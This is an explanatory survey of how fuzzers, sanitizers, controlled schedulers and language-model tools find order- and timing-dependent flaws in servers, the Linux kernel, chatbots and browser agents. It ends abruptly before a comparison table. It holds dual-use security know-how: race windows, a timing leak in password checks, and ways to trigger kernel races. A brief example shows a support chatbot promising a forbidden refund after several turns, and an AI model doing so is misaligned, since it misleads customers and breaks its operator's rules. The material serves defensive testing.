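# Automated discovery of multi-step and timing-dependent vulnerabilities in software and AI systems

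## Failures that depend on order and timing

Some software failures appear only after a particular series of actions, or only when two events happen in a particular order or close together in time. A program with such a flaw can respond correctly to each command when tested separately, but crash or pay out money twice when ordinary commands arrive in a certain order. AI systems also have these flaws, including driving software, chatbots and agents that operate a web browser.

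A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to harm. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, collects more than a dozen definitions, several of which cover accidents as well as deliberate attacks. A multi-step vulnerability appears only after a particular series of actions has put the system in the right state, while a timing-dependent one appears only when events happen in a particular order or within a particular window of time. Many vulnerabilities are both multi-step and timing-dependent.

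State means whatever a system carries over from earlier events that affects what it does next, such as who has logged in, which files are open, or what a user said five minutes ago. In *Fuzzers for stateful systems*, Daniele, Andarzian and Poll (2023) call each input a message and the series of messages in one test a trace. "Trace" can also describe a series of commands or actions. Some programs have state that nobody intended. For example, a program that never frees memory it has finished with will handle every input the same way for a very long time, until it runs out of memory and crashes.

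### A server that fails on one order of three commands

A toy server has three commands. REQUEST allocates a block of memory for the client, USE writes data to the block, and RELEASE frees it. The server stores the block's address in a variable called `slot`, which starts empty.

```
REQUEST:  slot = address of a new block
USE:      if slot is empty, refuse; otherwise write to the block
RELEASE:  if slot is empty, refuse; otherwise free the block
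```

The programmer forgot a line. RELEASE should also empty `slot`, and it doesn't, so the old address stays there after the block has gone. A tester who sends each command exactly once can do so in six orders:

| Trace | Result |
|---|---|
| REQUEST, USE, RELEASE | All three commands work |
| REQUEST, RELEASE, USE | USE writes to memory that the server has already given back |
| USE, REQUEST, RELEASE | The server refuses USE; the rest works |
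| RELEASE, REQUEST, USE | The server refuses RELEASE; the rest works |
| USE, RELEASE, REQUEST | The server refuses USE and RELEASE; REQUEST works |
| RELEASE, USE, REQUEST | The server refuses RELEASE and USE; REQUEST works |

All three commands are legitimate and well formed, and only one of their six possible orders causes harm. Testing each command by itself finds nothing. A tester can try all six orders here, but the number of traces grows far too quickly to try them all on a real server.

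Programmers call this flaw a use after free. MITRE's *CWE-416*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists real cases in which an ordinary event, a client disconnecting during a data transfer, triggered the flaw.

The toy server might not crash immediately, though. By the time USE runs, the old block may belong to another part of the program, and the write silently corrupts that part's data. A crash may follow much later, or never. *IdSan* (2020) describes how this delay makes the search for bad inputs less efficient, and how a sanitizer removes the delay. A sanitizer is code added to a program to report memory errors or data races (defined below) as they happen. AddressSanitizer, the best known for memory errors, keeps a separate record of which addresses are currently valid and checks it before each access. According to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018),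 this catches many unsafe accesses but not all of them.

LLVM's documentation page *AddressSanitizer* gives the tool's typical slowdown as a factor of two. It also includes a sample report for a tiny program with a use after free. The report shows the line that read the freed memory, the line that freed it and the line that allocated it, which is the harmful trace in reverse order. But a sanitizer can only check runs that take place. *SoK* (2018), an overview of these tools, states that each result is valid for a single run only, so a person or another tool still has to produce the harmful trace.

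### Two withdrawals from one account

The server handled one command at a time. Many programs do several things at once by using threads, which are separate series of steps that run side by side and share the same memory. An interleaving is one order in which the steps of several threads happen. The programmer usually doesn't choose this order, and it can change each time the program runs.

Suppose an account holds $100 and two requests to withdraw $80 arrive together. Thread A handles one and thread B the other. Each thread reads the balance, checks that it covers the amount, then records the new balance and pays.

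| Step | Safe interleaving | Harmful interleaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads $100 | A reads $100 |
| 2 | A checks: enough | B reads $100 |
| 3 | A records $20 and pays $80 | A checks: enough |
| 4 | B reads $20 | B checks: enough |
| 5 | B checks: not enough, so B refuses | A records $20 and pays $80 |
| 6 | | B records $20 and pays $80 |

In the harmful interleaving, the bank pays out $160 from an account that held $100, and its books show $20 remaining. Each thread works correctly on its own, since it checks the balance before paying. The withdrawals are safe only if one finishes before the other begins. Even so, the code could run for months without trouble, because each withdrawal takes a tiny fraction of a second and two requests on one account rarely overlap.

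This is a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of several concurrent operations happens first. MITRE's *CWE-362* has a similar example with transfers of 80 and 1 from a balance of 100, where a delayed write leaves 99 instead of 19. The code lacks atomicity, meaning that it does not behave as one indivisible step. Even adding one to a variable involves a read, a computation and a write, and another thread can run between them, though programmers often assume that such short code is too quick for anything to interfere with it. The problem is not specific to one programming language. The course notes for the University of Waterloo's *CS 489 / 698* give the same problem with two database clients, each withdrawing $100 from Alice's account.

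A data race is narrower than a race condition: it occurs when two threads access the same memory without synchronisation and at least one of them writes to it. People often confuse the two terms, but the difference matters for testing. If the bank's programmer puts a lock around each individual read and write of the balance, the data races are gone, but the double payment can still happen because B can read the balance after A has read it and before A has recorded the new one. The blog post *Race Condition vs. Data Race* works through a money transfer with this defect. It also covers the reverse case, in which threads set an "activity" flag on an account without a lock. That is a data race, but probably a harmless one if the flag only helps staff pick accounts to audit in the evening. Older papers may define these terms differently. In *What Are Race Conditions?*, Netzer and Miller complained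 in 1992 that the literature had no agreed terms, and their own definition of a data race depends on whether a block of code runs atomically.

Of the two, data races are much easier to detect automatically, because a tool only has to watch memory accesses and doesn't need information about the program's purpose. LLVM's *ThreadSanitizer* does this, typically slowing the program by a factor of 5 to 15. Elver's *The Linux Kernel Concurrency Sanitizer* describes a tool that pauses selected memory accesses for a random interval, by default up to 80 microseconds, to give a conflicting access more time to occur. Elver also shows a bug in which a second thread writes to a kernel variable that only one thread at a time may write to. Because the threads use properly marked operations, this is not a data race, and the tool can report it only if a developer has first written the rule into the code.

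### Deciding whether a test has failed

That rule is an oracle, the check that decides whether a test exposed a failure. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a function that tests for leap years. The function returns "false" for 1900, and to judge that answer, the oracle needs an independent source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats this as a bottleneck for automated testing in general, because without an automated oracle a person has to check each result.

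A sanitizer is a good oracle for the toy server but a poor one for the bank, because once the locks are in place nothing crashes and no memory error occurs. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) makes the general point that oracles which watch for failures at run time can miss silent semantic errors. To catch such errors in the bank, somebody has to write a rule such as "the money paid out plus the money left must equal the money at the start".

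Automated tools often need help to find errors in the order of messages. In 2018, a flaw was disclosed in libssh, a library for secure remote logins. A client could skip the login by sending a server that used libssh the message that servers normally send to confirm a successful login. This attack doesn't require a memory error. Daniele and colleagues conclude that testers cannot fully automate the detection of such bugs, because they need either a specification of the allowed behaviour or a person to inspect the behaviour afterwards.

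### Three ways in which timing matters

Both toy examples depend on the order of events. A tester who can control which step comes next can trigger such a flaw without matching exact durations. A controlled scheduler, a tool that selects which thread runs next, can force the harmful interleaving of the two withdrawals every time.

Other flaws come from a window between a check and a use. In the standard case, a privileged program checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. Between the two operations, somebody can make the name point to a different file, and the program then writes to a file that the user had no right to touch. MITRE's *CWE-367* classes this as a type of race condition, though the boundary with other races is blurry (the withdrawals also contain a check and a use). In practice, the difference is that the length of the window affects how often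 a test succeeds. MITRE warns that tests from outside the program will not detect races with very narrow windows, and suggests inserting delays to widen them. Shortening the window in the finished product makes the flaw harder to trigger but does not remove it.

Timing can also leak secrets. Suppose a program checks a password guess against the stored password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with a correct beginning takes slightly longer to reject than one that is wrong from the start, so the response time reveals information about the password. The program always gives the right answer, so a tester looking only for crashes or wrong answers would miss the leak. No unusual order of events triggers this failure. Time is instead an output of the system, and the oracle has to compare durations over many runs.

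### The same failures in AI systems

A driving policy is a program, usually trained on data or in simulation, that turns sensor readings into steering and braking. A policy might cope with another car overtaking, cutting in and braking ahead when these happen separately. If one car does all three in a row, the gap may already be too short when the braking starts. The trace is the series of manoeuvres, and the state includes the positions and speeds of both cars. A collision is easy to detect automatically, but it is the policy's fault only if a better driver could have avoided it.

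With a chatbot, the conversation so far is the main part of the state. A customer-service bot might state the refund rules correctly on the first turn, then promise a forbidden refund on the sixth, after the customer has corrected an order number and changed the subject twice. A tester who asks one question per conversation will miss this failure. No sanitizer can detect a bad promise, so a person or another model has to judge the transcript. Because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, the same sequence of messages may fail on one run and pass on the next.

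Agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with tools, also have a window between check and use, and it is much wider. An agent reads a web page, spends some seconds working out what to do, and then acts on a page that may have changed. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 10 open-source browser agents on nine constructed cases and five real websites. In one case, the user told the agent to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. In another, a pop-up appeared over the link the agent was about to click. All 10 agents failed on at least one type of change. Agents that select a page element by its identity often coped with pop-ups, whereas those that click at screen coordinates did not. Neither design protected against changed prices or expired login codes.

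The constructed pages changed on a fixed schedule, which made the failures repeatable. The results therefore show what happens when a page changes at a bad moment, but give little evidence of how often this happens in everyday use. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), which studied the gaps between an agent's successive tool calls, needs similar caution. Manual examination of 66 tasks found a possible check-to-use flaw in 56, but this counts opportunities for failure, not observed failures. In a simulated workplace-chat environment, the gap between two such calls averaged 1.7 seconds. Merging the calls into one tool cut it to 0.07 seconds, though by MITRE's reasoning about files, shortening the gap does not remove the flaw. The research is young, and a 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, has only two papers in this category.

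### Search methods and how to compare them

Mutation fuzzing is automated testing that repeatedly alters earlier inputs and keeps those that cause new behaviour. When testing a server, a fuzzer can also swap, repeat or drop whole messages. Learning-based testing uses a model or policy learned from earlier results to choose the next test. For example, a tool might map a server's states from its replies and use the map to decide what to send. Language-model agents can read a program's source code, guess where a flaw lies, and write and run a test of that guess. In human red teaming, people who have permission to make a system fail use their experience to decide what to try.

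Coverage and cost are two of the four measures that help to compare these methods. Coverage is the share of a system's possible behaviour that the tests have reached, and it depends heavily on what is counted. The trace REQUEST, USE, RELEASE runs every command of the toy server but only one of the six possible orders, and it misses the bug. Cost is the computing time, AI model fees and hours of work needed to find and reproduce a failure, including the hours people spend on false alarms.

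Scalability describes how coverage and resource use change as the system, the traces or the number of threads grows. A method that needs few resources on a server with three commands can be useless on an operating system kernel. Required expertise is what people must know and prepare before a method works. A fuzzer may need example inputs to start from and a harness, the code that connects it to the part of the system it tests. A data-race detector needs very little knowledge of the application, but someone who knows how the accounts should add up has to supply the rule that catches the double withdrawal.

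## How fast the search space grows

The toy server has six traces that use each command once. If commands may repeat, there are 27 traces of length three. One of the new traces is REQUEST, RELEASE, RELEASE, which exposes a second flaw by freeing the same block twice. The number of traces grows quickly with more commands and longer traces, and the number of interleavings also grows quickly.

### Counting traces and interleavings

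With m message types, there are `m^L` traces of length L, because each message can be any of the m types. A server with 20 message types has 20^5, or 3.2 million, traces of length five. A machine that runs 1,000 traces a second can run them all in under an hour. At length ten there are about 10 trillion traces, and the same machine would take about 325 years.

These figures treat all messages of one type as identical. If each message also carries one byte of data, which can take 256 values, the tester has 5,120 possible messages at each position. The number of traces of length five then rises from 3.2 million to about 3.5 quintillion (3.5 × 10^18). Most of these differences are irrelevant to any particular bug, but the tester doesn't know in advance which ones matter.

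The two withdrawals, with three steps each, can interleave in 20 ways. An interleaving fills a row of six slots, and each thread's steps keep their own order, so choosing thread A's three slots determines where every step goes. The number of interleavings is therefore the number of ways to choose three slots out of six.

The same reasoning works for n threads of k steps each. All nk steps together can stand in a row in (nk)! ways, where the exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to that one. But each thread's steps must stay in program order, and only one in k! arrangements keeps a given thread's steps in order. Dividing by k! once for each thread gives the count:

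```
interleavings = (nk)! / (k!)^n
```

| Threads | Steps per thread | Interleavings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 184,756 |
| 2 | 20 | about 138 billion |
| 3 | 10 | about 5.6 trillion |

*Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (Musuvathi and Qadeer, 2007) gives this formula as an upper limit, since locks and other forms of waiting rule out some orders. The documentation for the program verifier ESBMC gives the version for threads of unequal length. A step here is a single access to shared memory, so 20 steps is very little code.

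Schedulers produce some interleavings far more often than others, so these counts are not probabilities. Of the 20 interleavings of the two withdrawals, 18 pay out twice, but in practice one of the two safe ones nearly always occurs. Other bugs occur in only a few interleavings, and the scheduler seldom produces those.

### When a race also needs the right inputs

Triggering a race in an operating system kernel requires the right inputs and the right schedule, which *Breaking the Coupling* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls the input dimension and the schedule dimension. The inputs determine whether two threads ever access the same memory in a conflicting way, and the schedule determines whether they do so at the same moment. Each pair of inputs has its own set of interleavings, so the size of the search space is the number of input pairs multiplied by the number of interleavings per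 pair.

*Snowboard* (Gong, Altınbüken and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in tests of the Linux kernel. A kernel's inputs are sequences of system calls, the requests that programs make to it, such as a request to open a file. The team had 129,876 sequences from a fuzzer, which form about 8.4 billion pairs. Their system ran 193.8 tests a minute on a cloud machine with 30 virtual processors. At that rate, running each pair once would take about 83 years, and each run would cover only one interleaving.

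In one of the bugs they found, a thread adds a new network tunnel to a shared list before filling in one of the tunnel's fields. If a second thread looks up the tunnel between these two steps and tries to transmit through it, the kernel crashes. To trigger the crash, the two input sequences must refer to the same tunnel, and the lookup must happen at that moment. Because the threads follow the kernel's locking rules, the team could not rely on a data-race detector to locate the bug. It had been in the kernel for three years, since a developer introduced it while fixing another concurrency bug. A different bug from the same project had a timing window of a single machine instruction.

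A tester can't solve one half of the problem and then the other. *Snowboard* ran each sequence alone, recorded which memory it used, and predicted which pairs would communicate through shared memory. When predicted pairs were run together, the communication occurred in only about 36% of the tests. Running two sequences at once can change which memory the kernel gives each, or which path each takes through the code.

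### Searching without partial credit

A search can skip most of a huge space if it gets feedback on partial progress. Suppose a flaw needs five particular messages in order, out of 20 types. If the tester gets a signal after each correct message, they can keep the correct beginning and guess only the next message. Each message then takes 20 random tries on average, so the whole sequence takes about 100. If the only signal is the crash at the end, random guessing takes 3.2 million tries on average.

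Most mutation fuzzers use code coverage as the signal. They keep an input if it runs some part of the program that no earlier input has run. This works when each step towards a bug reaches new code, but it fails on the toy server. Once a fuzzer has tried REQUEST, USE, RELEASE, neither the harmful trace REQUEST, RELEASE, USE nor its prefix REQUEST, RELEASE runs any new code, so the fuzzer discards the prefix instead of building on it.

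*AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a maze program that has a bug at the goal. A fuzzer runs almost all of the program's code within a few moves. After that, it gets the same feedback at the start of the maze as it does one step from the goal. A developer can fix this by adding an annotation, a line of code that reports the player's coordinates to the fuzzer, so that each new position counts as progress.

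It is harder to know what to report in ordinary software. Vadayath and colleagues had a language model write annotations for a benchmark of real programs with known bugs. The fuzzer triggered bugs faster in 16 cases and more slowly in 18. Annotations written by human experts did about as well, so the mixed results were not due to the model. Extra feedback can keep a fuzzer in the wrong part of a program, which partly explains the results. In one case the fuzzer reached the faulty code 4 million times before triggering the bug, then kept returning to it, reaching it almost 64 million times by the end of the day.

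In *From Coverage to Causes*, Ganguly and Menzies (2025) mixed 160 JavaScript programs that trigger known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with about 3,000 harmless ones. They then kept only programs that added coverage, as a fuzzer would. On average, this kept about 22% of the dangerous programs and nearly half of the harmless ones. The result suggests that coverage is a poor guide to which inputs are worth developing further. It does not mean that fuzzers miss 78% of bugs, because a real fuzzer would save any input that crashed the engine, whatever its coverage. *Testing Storage-System Correctness* (2026), a review, treats this weakness of coverage as a structural limit in systems with a lot of state, not as a defect of particular fuzzers.

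Coverage is even less useful for interleavings. Two withdrawals that wrongly both succeed run the same lines of code as two withdrawals from an account with enough money for both. Syzkaller, the standard fuzzer for the Linux kernel, leaves the order of threads to the kernel's own scheduler. It has found over 5,000 bugs, of which only about 10% involve concurrency, according to *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025). *SoK: From Finding to Deployment* (2026) reviews fixed bugs from syzbot, a public service that runs Syzkaller continuously, and attributes 19.3% of reports to concurrency and 7.4% to state carried between system calls. These percentages are shares of what the fuzzer found, so they can't show how common such bugs are in the kernel.

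A tool can detect partial progress toward a race if it measures something other than coverage. Zhang, Bai and colleagues run pairs of system-call sequences together without controlling the order, and look for cases where two threads access the same memory within a short time of each other and at least one of them writes. They queue only these pairs for a slower stage, in which a scheduler tries to make the two accesses overlap. In three weeks this exposed 187 data races in eight parts of Linux 6.17, of which the team judged 59 harmful and 128 benign.

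### Why the search is still feasible

Most of the 138 billion interleavings of two 20-step threads switch between the threads many times, but many bugs need only a few switches. A preemption is a switch in which the scheduler stops a thread that could have continued. The double withdrawal needs only one preemption, just after A reads the balance. B then runs from start to finish, and A continues with the outdated balance.

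Musuvathi and Qadeer proved that if a tester fixes the number of preemptions, the number of interleavings grows only polynomially with the length of the threads. For example, if two threads of 20 steps never wait for each other, there are 780 ways to place two preemptions among the 40 steps. The preemptions split the run into at most four uninterrupted stretches, which can occur in at most 4!, or 24, orders. That makes at most 18,720 interleavings, few enough for a computer to test them all. Randomised schedulers also exploit this smaller search space to guarantee a minimum chance of hitting a bug on each run.

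The two researchers found nine unknown bugs in real programs this way, and none needed more than two preemptions. However, their method tries runs with few preemptions first, so it would find these bugs before any that need more.

Bugs that no single tool had selected would be better evidence. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 such bugs in *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel*. Of all 376,288 changes to the main version of Linux between January 2019 and June 2023, 63,022 had descriptions containing words such as "race", "deadlock" and "mutex". Two reviewers read these in random order until they had confirmed 200 fixes of concurrency bugs, which took 1,633 changes.

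Of the 200 bugs, 197 (98.5%) need at most two threads, and 28 of those need only one. Adding a third 10-step thread to two others of the same length multiplies the number of interleavings by 30 million, and a tester would also have to combine inputs in threes instead of pairs. The sample may somewhat understate the share of kernel bugs that need three or more threads, because it contains only bugs that somebody found and fixed, and bugs that need more threads are probably harder to find. Two-thread bugs can also be hard to find. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) describes one in Firefox's JavaScript engine that needs several ordering constraints to hold at once, within a window of one statement.

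The study's thread count also leaves out interrupt handlers. An interrupt is a signal, usually from a device, that makes a processor suspend its current work and run code called a handler. In the study, 55 bugs (27.5%) appear only when a specific interrupt occurs. One example is a deadlock, a state in which each task waits for another forever. This deadlock requires two threads and an interrupt at a particular moment. A tool that explores every order of the two threads but never triggers the interrupt will miss it.

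Ninety of the bugs (45.0%) cannot appear in the virtual machines that syzbot uses, because they depend on a physical device or a type of processor that those machines don't provide. More testing time on those machines would not expose these bugs, regardless of the number of combinations. The two reviewers agreed less often on this question than on interrupts, so this share is less certain.

The location of the bugs is more useful for narrowing the search. Device drivers contain 88 of the 200 bugs, and 61 of those are in the code that starts, stops, resets or removes a device. Many occur when opposite operations overlap, such as when one thread registers a device while another removes it. A tester with limited time can try these pairs of operations first.

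The researchers could establish how 85 of the bugs came to light. Developers found 56 of them (65.9%) manually, through code review, debugging or their own tests, while syzbot found 18 and other tools 11. With so few bugs, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way. The bugs also lasted a long time: 1,258 days on average between the change that introduced a bug and the one that fixed it, against 765 days for kernel bugs in general. The first average rests on the 104 concurrency bugs whose origin the researchers could trace, the second on 57,217 bugs. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used the same kind of origin tags on 125,183 bugs and got an overall average of 2.1 years, which is almost the same. Race conditions lasted more than twice as long as other types, Qu adds in *Who Writes the Bugs?*

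The keyword search used to build the sample missed some concurrency fixes. When Gong, Lin and colleagues checked 100 random changes by hand, they found five concurrency fixes, only three of which their keywords had caught. The descriptions of the other two never mentioned concurrency, so the study may underrepresent bugs that developers fixed without recognising or naming them as races. The reviewers also relied on code, descriptions and mailing-list discussions, and did not reproduce the bugs.

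The period matters most for the 65.9% figure because the fixes end in mid-2023, before language-model agents could do serious work on kernel code. Qualys' *RefluXFS* (2026), published in July, describes a race condition in a Linux file system that the company's researchers found by adding Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to a manual audit. In the same month, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* covered another race, which an intern had found with AI help on a first kernel project. Notebookcheck reported that Mythos had found one flaw in a section of kernel code but missed a related race, which a human later discovered. Three cases can't replace the study's percentage, and the first two would be hard to count in it because people and a model found those bugs together.

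## Mutation fuzzing with sequences of messages and commands

Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs mutation fuzzers continuously on open-source software, and has helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects. Its fuzzers are stateless, meaning they test each input independently of earlier ones. Siroš, Singelée and Preneel (2026) note in *InterceptFuzz* that stateless fuzzing is enough for programs that process every input independently. A network server's response to a message can depend on earlier messages, so a fuzzer for servers has to search over whole message sequences, or traces.

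### The basic loop

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a corpus, which is a collection of seed inputs. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose an input from the corpus.
2. Change it at random, for example by flipping bits or by deleting or copying blocks of bytes.
3. Run the program on the changed input.
4. If the program crashes, save the input for the developers. If the input ran new code, add it to the corpus. Otherwise discard it.

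*AFLNet Five Years Later* (Meng, Pham and colleagues, 2024) describes how AFL, the fuzzer on which many network fuzzers build, detects new code with a table of jumps between blocks of the program. AFL gives each block a number. When the program moves from one block to another, AFL combines the two numbers into a position in the table and adds one to the count there. It keeps an input that fills an empty position or raises a count. It makes more variations of inputs that are short and run quickly.

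### From a file to a trace

Before 2020, testers had two main workarounds for using this loop on a server. One was to join all the messages of a trace into a single file, with markers between them, and have a harness split the file again. But the fuzzer changes every part of the file alike, so it may corrupt the login at the start and cause the server to reject everything that follows. The other workaround was a harness that logged in by itself and gave the fuzzer control of one later message. This protects the login, but someone has to write a new harness for every state, and the tests miss any flaw that needs two altered messages.

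Tools such as BooFuzz instead generate traces from a handwritten model of the protocol, so they can only test behaviour included in that model.

Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury adapted the fuzzing loop to traces in *AFLNET*. Their fuzzer, AFLNet, starts from recorded traffic between a real client and the server. It splits each recording into a sequence of messages, or trace, and uses that as a seed input. It can replace, insert, duplicate or delete whole messages, drawing on a pool of messages from the recordings, and it can still change single bytes within a message. It can also combine several changes in one test, for example swapping two messages by making two replacements.

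AFLNet also has to identify the server's current state. Many servers put a status code in each reply. An FTP server, for instance, answers 331 when it has accepted a user name and 230 when the login is complete. AFLNet treats each code as a state and each change from one code to the next as a transition, and it builds a map of the states and transitions it has seen. In the 2024 version, AFL's table is split evenly between state transitions and jumps in the code, so AFLNet adds a trace with a new transition to the corpus even if the trace runs no new code.

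This could solve the toy server's problem, where REQUEST, RELEASE was a step towards the bug but ran no new code. Suppose the server answers REQUEST with code 1, USE with code 2 and RELEASE with code 3. The trace REQUEST, USE, RELEASE produces the transitions from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. The trace REQUEST, RELEASE adds a transition from 1 to 3, so AFLNet keeps it, and a later mutation only has to add USE at the end to reach the bug. But if the server answers every successful command with the same "OK", the trace adds no new transition, and AFLNet discards it just as AFL would.

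Pham and colleagues illustrate one round of the loop with LightFTP, a small file server. The recorded trace sends a user name and a password, creates a directory, uploads a file and quits. AFLNet first picks a target state. Once it has enough statistics, it favours states that few traces have reached and states that have led to new discoveries before. If it picks 331, the state after the user name, it divides the trace into three parts:

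- The prefix is the user-name message, which takes the server to the target state. AFLNet leaves it unchanged.
- The middle part is the password message, which the client sends in that state. AFLNet mutates it.
- The suffix is everything else. AFLNet sends it unchanged, because the effect of a mutation may appear only in later replies.

A mutation might produce a wrong password. The server then returns 530, "not logged in", both for the password and for the commands in the suffix. The code 530 is new, so AFLNet adds the trace to the corpus and the state to its map.

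### A shortcut in a media server

Live555 is a video-streaming server that runs on devices such as internet-connected cameras. In the standard protocol, a client sends SETUP to prepare a stream and then PLAY to start it. Live555's developers added a nonstandard shortcut that lets a client put the server directly into the playing state by including a time range in the SETUP message. They noted in a code comment that the protocol doesn't allow this but some clients do it.

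AFLNet started from recordings of ordinary streaming sessions. A random mutation produced a trace that took the shortcut. AFLNet kept that trace and mutated it further until the Live555 server read memory it had already freed. This took 1 hour and 38 minutes on average. The flaw received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and the server's maintainer patched it quickly.

The experiment ran each of three fuzzers 20 times, for 24 hours each time. BooFuzz never found the flaw, because its model followed the standard and so had no shortcut. AFLnwe, a version of AFL that sends its inputs over a network but does not track states, didn't find it either.

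This is good evidence that AFLNet can find a multi-step vulnerability, but weaker evidence that it does so because it tracks states. AFLnwe took somewhat longer than AFLNet to find the other three Live555 flaws in the experiment, and reached about the same code coverage. On LightFTP, AFLNet covered 121% more branches (the alternative paths at each decision in the code). But AFLNet also mutates whole messages, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from state feedback.

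### How much state feedback adds

Meng and colleagues, including all three of AFLNet's creators, later tested the parts of the tool separately. They ran each version ten times for 24 hours on 12 servers from ProFuzzBench, a public benchmark for network fuzzers. One version used only code coverage to decide which traces to keep. Another also used state transitions but was otherwise the same.

State feedback increased branch coverage by an average of 0.01%. Coverage rose on eight servers and fell on four, but most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Only three were substantial by the team's threshold: a gain of 1.4% on Bftpd and losses of 2.4% on LightFTP and 1.1% on OpenSSH.

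The number of state transitions grew far more, by an average of 35.67 times the original number. Nearly all of this increase came from OpenSSH, which went from about 94 transitions to 30,481, and DNSmasq, which went from 283 to 27,364. The average increase across the other ten servers was 72%. Meng and colleagues found no link between the number of states a fuzzer observed and the amount of code it covered.

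Branch coverage misses changes in order, so a count of crashes would be more convincing. Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues (2021) reported one earlier in *Nyx-Net*, where they ran AFLNet with and without state feedback on ProFuzzBench. The two versions had almost identical coverage and crashed the same four servers.

State feedback is more useful when the tester cannot measure code coverage, as with a remote server. Meng and colleagues switched off code-coverage feedback and compared state feedback with no feedback. State feedback significantly increased the number of branches covered on six of the 12 servers. It made almost no difference on DCMTK, a medical-imaging server for which AFLNet's map has only three entries.

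### Better labels for states

One explanation for these results is that status codes do not reliably identify states. FTP and HTTP each use the same code to confirm that different commands succeeded, and some protocols have no status codes. Later fuzzers therefore look for the state inside the program.

*StateAFL* (2021) describes a fuzzer that takes snapshots of a server's long-lived memory and labels each one with a fuzzy hash, which is designed to give similar contents the same label. The tester doesn't have to write any code for a new protocol.

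In *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing*, Ba, Böhme and colleagues (2022) identify a program's state from the variables programmers use to record it. They examined 50 widely used protocol programs and found that all of them store the state as a named constant, such as INIT or READY. Their tool, SGFuzz, tracks every variable whose type is a fixed list of such names and keeps any trace that produces a new sequence of values.

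"Stateful Greybox Fuzzing" explains the advantage with H2O, a web server that must receive a request's header before its data. As with the toy server, if a fuzzer has already sent the two in the wrong order, sending them in the right order adds no new coverage, even though only the right order leads to the code that processes the data. SGFuzz keeps the correctly ordered trace because the state variable takes a different series of values.

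In 20 runs of 23 hours on eight programs, SGFuzz produced 33 times as many state sequences as LibFuzzer, the stateless fuzzer it is based on. It covered only 2.2% more branches, but it took about half as long to reach LibFuzzer's final coverage and to expose known stateful bugs. These results are better evidence for state feedback than AFLNet's because they include the time needed to find bugs.

The method depends on choosing the right variables. In Gstreamer, a media program, one tracked variable held a confidence score from 1 to 100. SGFuzz treated each score as a state, spent its time collecting combinations of scores, and covered 2.5% fewer branches than LibFuzzer. When the team excluded that variable, SGFuzz did better. SGFuzz can also miss a relevant variable. It would not track the toy server's `slot`, because `slot` holds a memory address, not a named constant.

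### Why network fuzzing is slow

A fuzzer testing a graphics library can run thousands of inputs a second. Meng and colleagues report that AFLNet averages about 20 traces a second, and other teams report lower rates. At 20 a second, it runs about 1.7 million traces a day, roughly half of the 3.2 million possible traces of five messages drawn from 20 types.

In *On the (in)Efficiency of Fuzzing Network Protocols*, Andarzian, Daniele and Poll measured how long each part of network fuzzing takes. Their figures imply that each trace requires about 30 milliseconds in the operating system's network code, 10 for switching between the fuzzer and the server, and 47 for starting and stopping the server. These steps alone limit a fuzzer to about 11 traces a second. AFLNet also pauses between messages, because some servers drop the connection if a new message arrives before they have replied, and it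 runs a clean-up script after every trace.

Some of this delay is easy to avoid. Andarzian and colleagues replaced the network connection with a simulated one, which raised AFLNet's speed from 14 to 29 messages a second on Live555 and from 12 to 49 on LightFTP. Keeping the server running between traces would save more time, but then one trace can affect the next.

Snapshots solve both problems. Nyx-Net runs the server in a virtual machine and saves its entire state just before the first message arrives. After each test it restores only the memory that has changed, which it can do about 12,000 times a second for a small program. Files and databases also return to their earlier state, so testers don't need a clean-up script.

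A further snapshot, taken partway through a trace, saves the fuzzer from resending a long prefix for every variation. Schumilo and colleagues give the example of a trace of 120 messages in which the fuzzer mutates only the last 20. Testing 50 variations takes 6,000 messages without the extra snapshot but 1,100 with it, because the fuzzer sends the first 100 messages only once. Nyx-Net creates this snapshot with little overhead and discards it when moving to another trace.

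On ProFuzzBench, Nyx-Net ran up to 300 times as many tests as AFLNet in the same time. On about half of the servers, it covered more code in five minutes than AFLNet did in 24 hours, and it crashed two servers that no other fuzzer in the comparison crashed. These gains are far larger than any from state feedback. However, the tester has to install a modified hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines).

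Resetting a program to a clean state can also hide a bug. AFLNet crashed DCMTK because memory corruption built up until the program failed. Nyx-Net's resets removed the corruption, so it found the crash only in some runs. With AddressSanitizer enabled, Nyx-Net found the bug within ten seconds.

### Message grammar from language models

Random changes to bytes often produce messages that the server rejects immediately. ChatAFL, which builds on AFLNet, prompts a language model for the grammar of each message type so that it can mutate only the data and leave the command words unchanged. It also prompts the model for additional seed inputs, and for new messages when coverage stops growing. ChatAFL handles only text-based protocols, and the protocol must be covered by the model's training data.

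ChatAFL's gains over AFLNet are uneven. In the three runs reported in *MultiFuzz* (2025), ChatAFL recorded 160 state transitions to AFLNet's 84, but covered only 1.8% more branches. *APFuzz* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatAFL on eight text-based servers. It covered 12% more branches than AFLNet on one server and 24% fewer on another.

Wang and colleagues compared several of AFLNet's successors, including their own, in five 24-hour runs on each of 13 servers. Speed in the table means traces per second relative to AFLNet.

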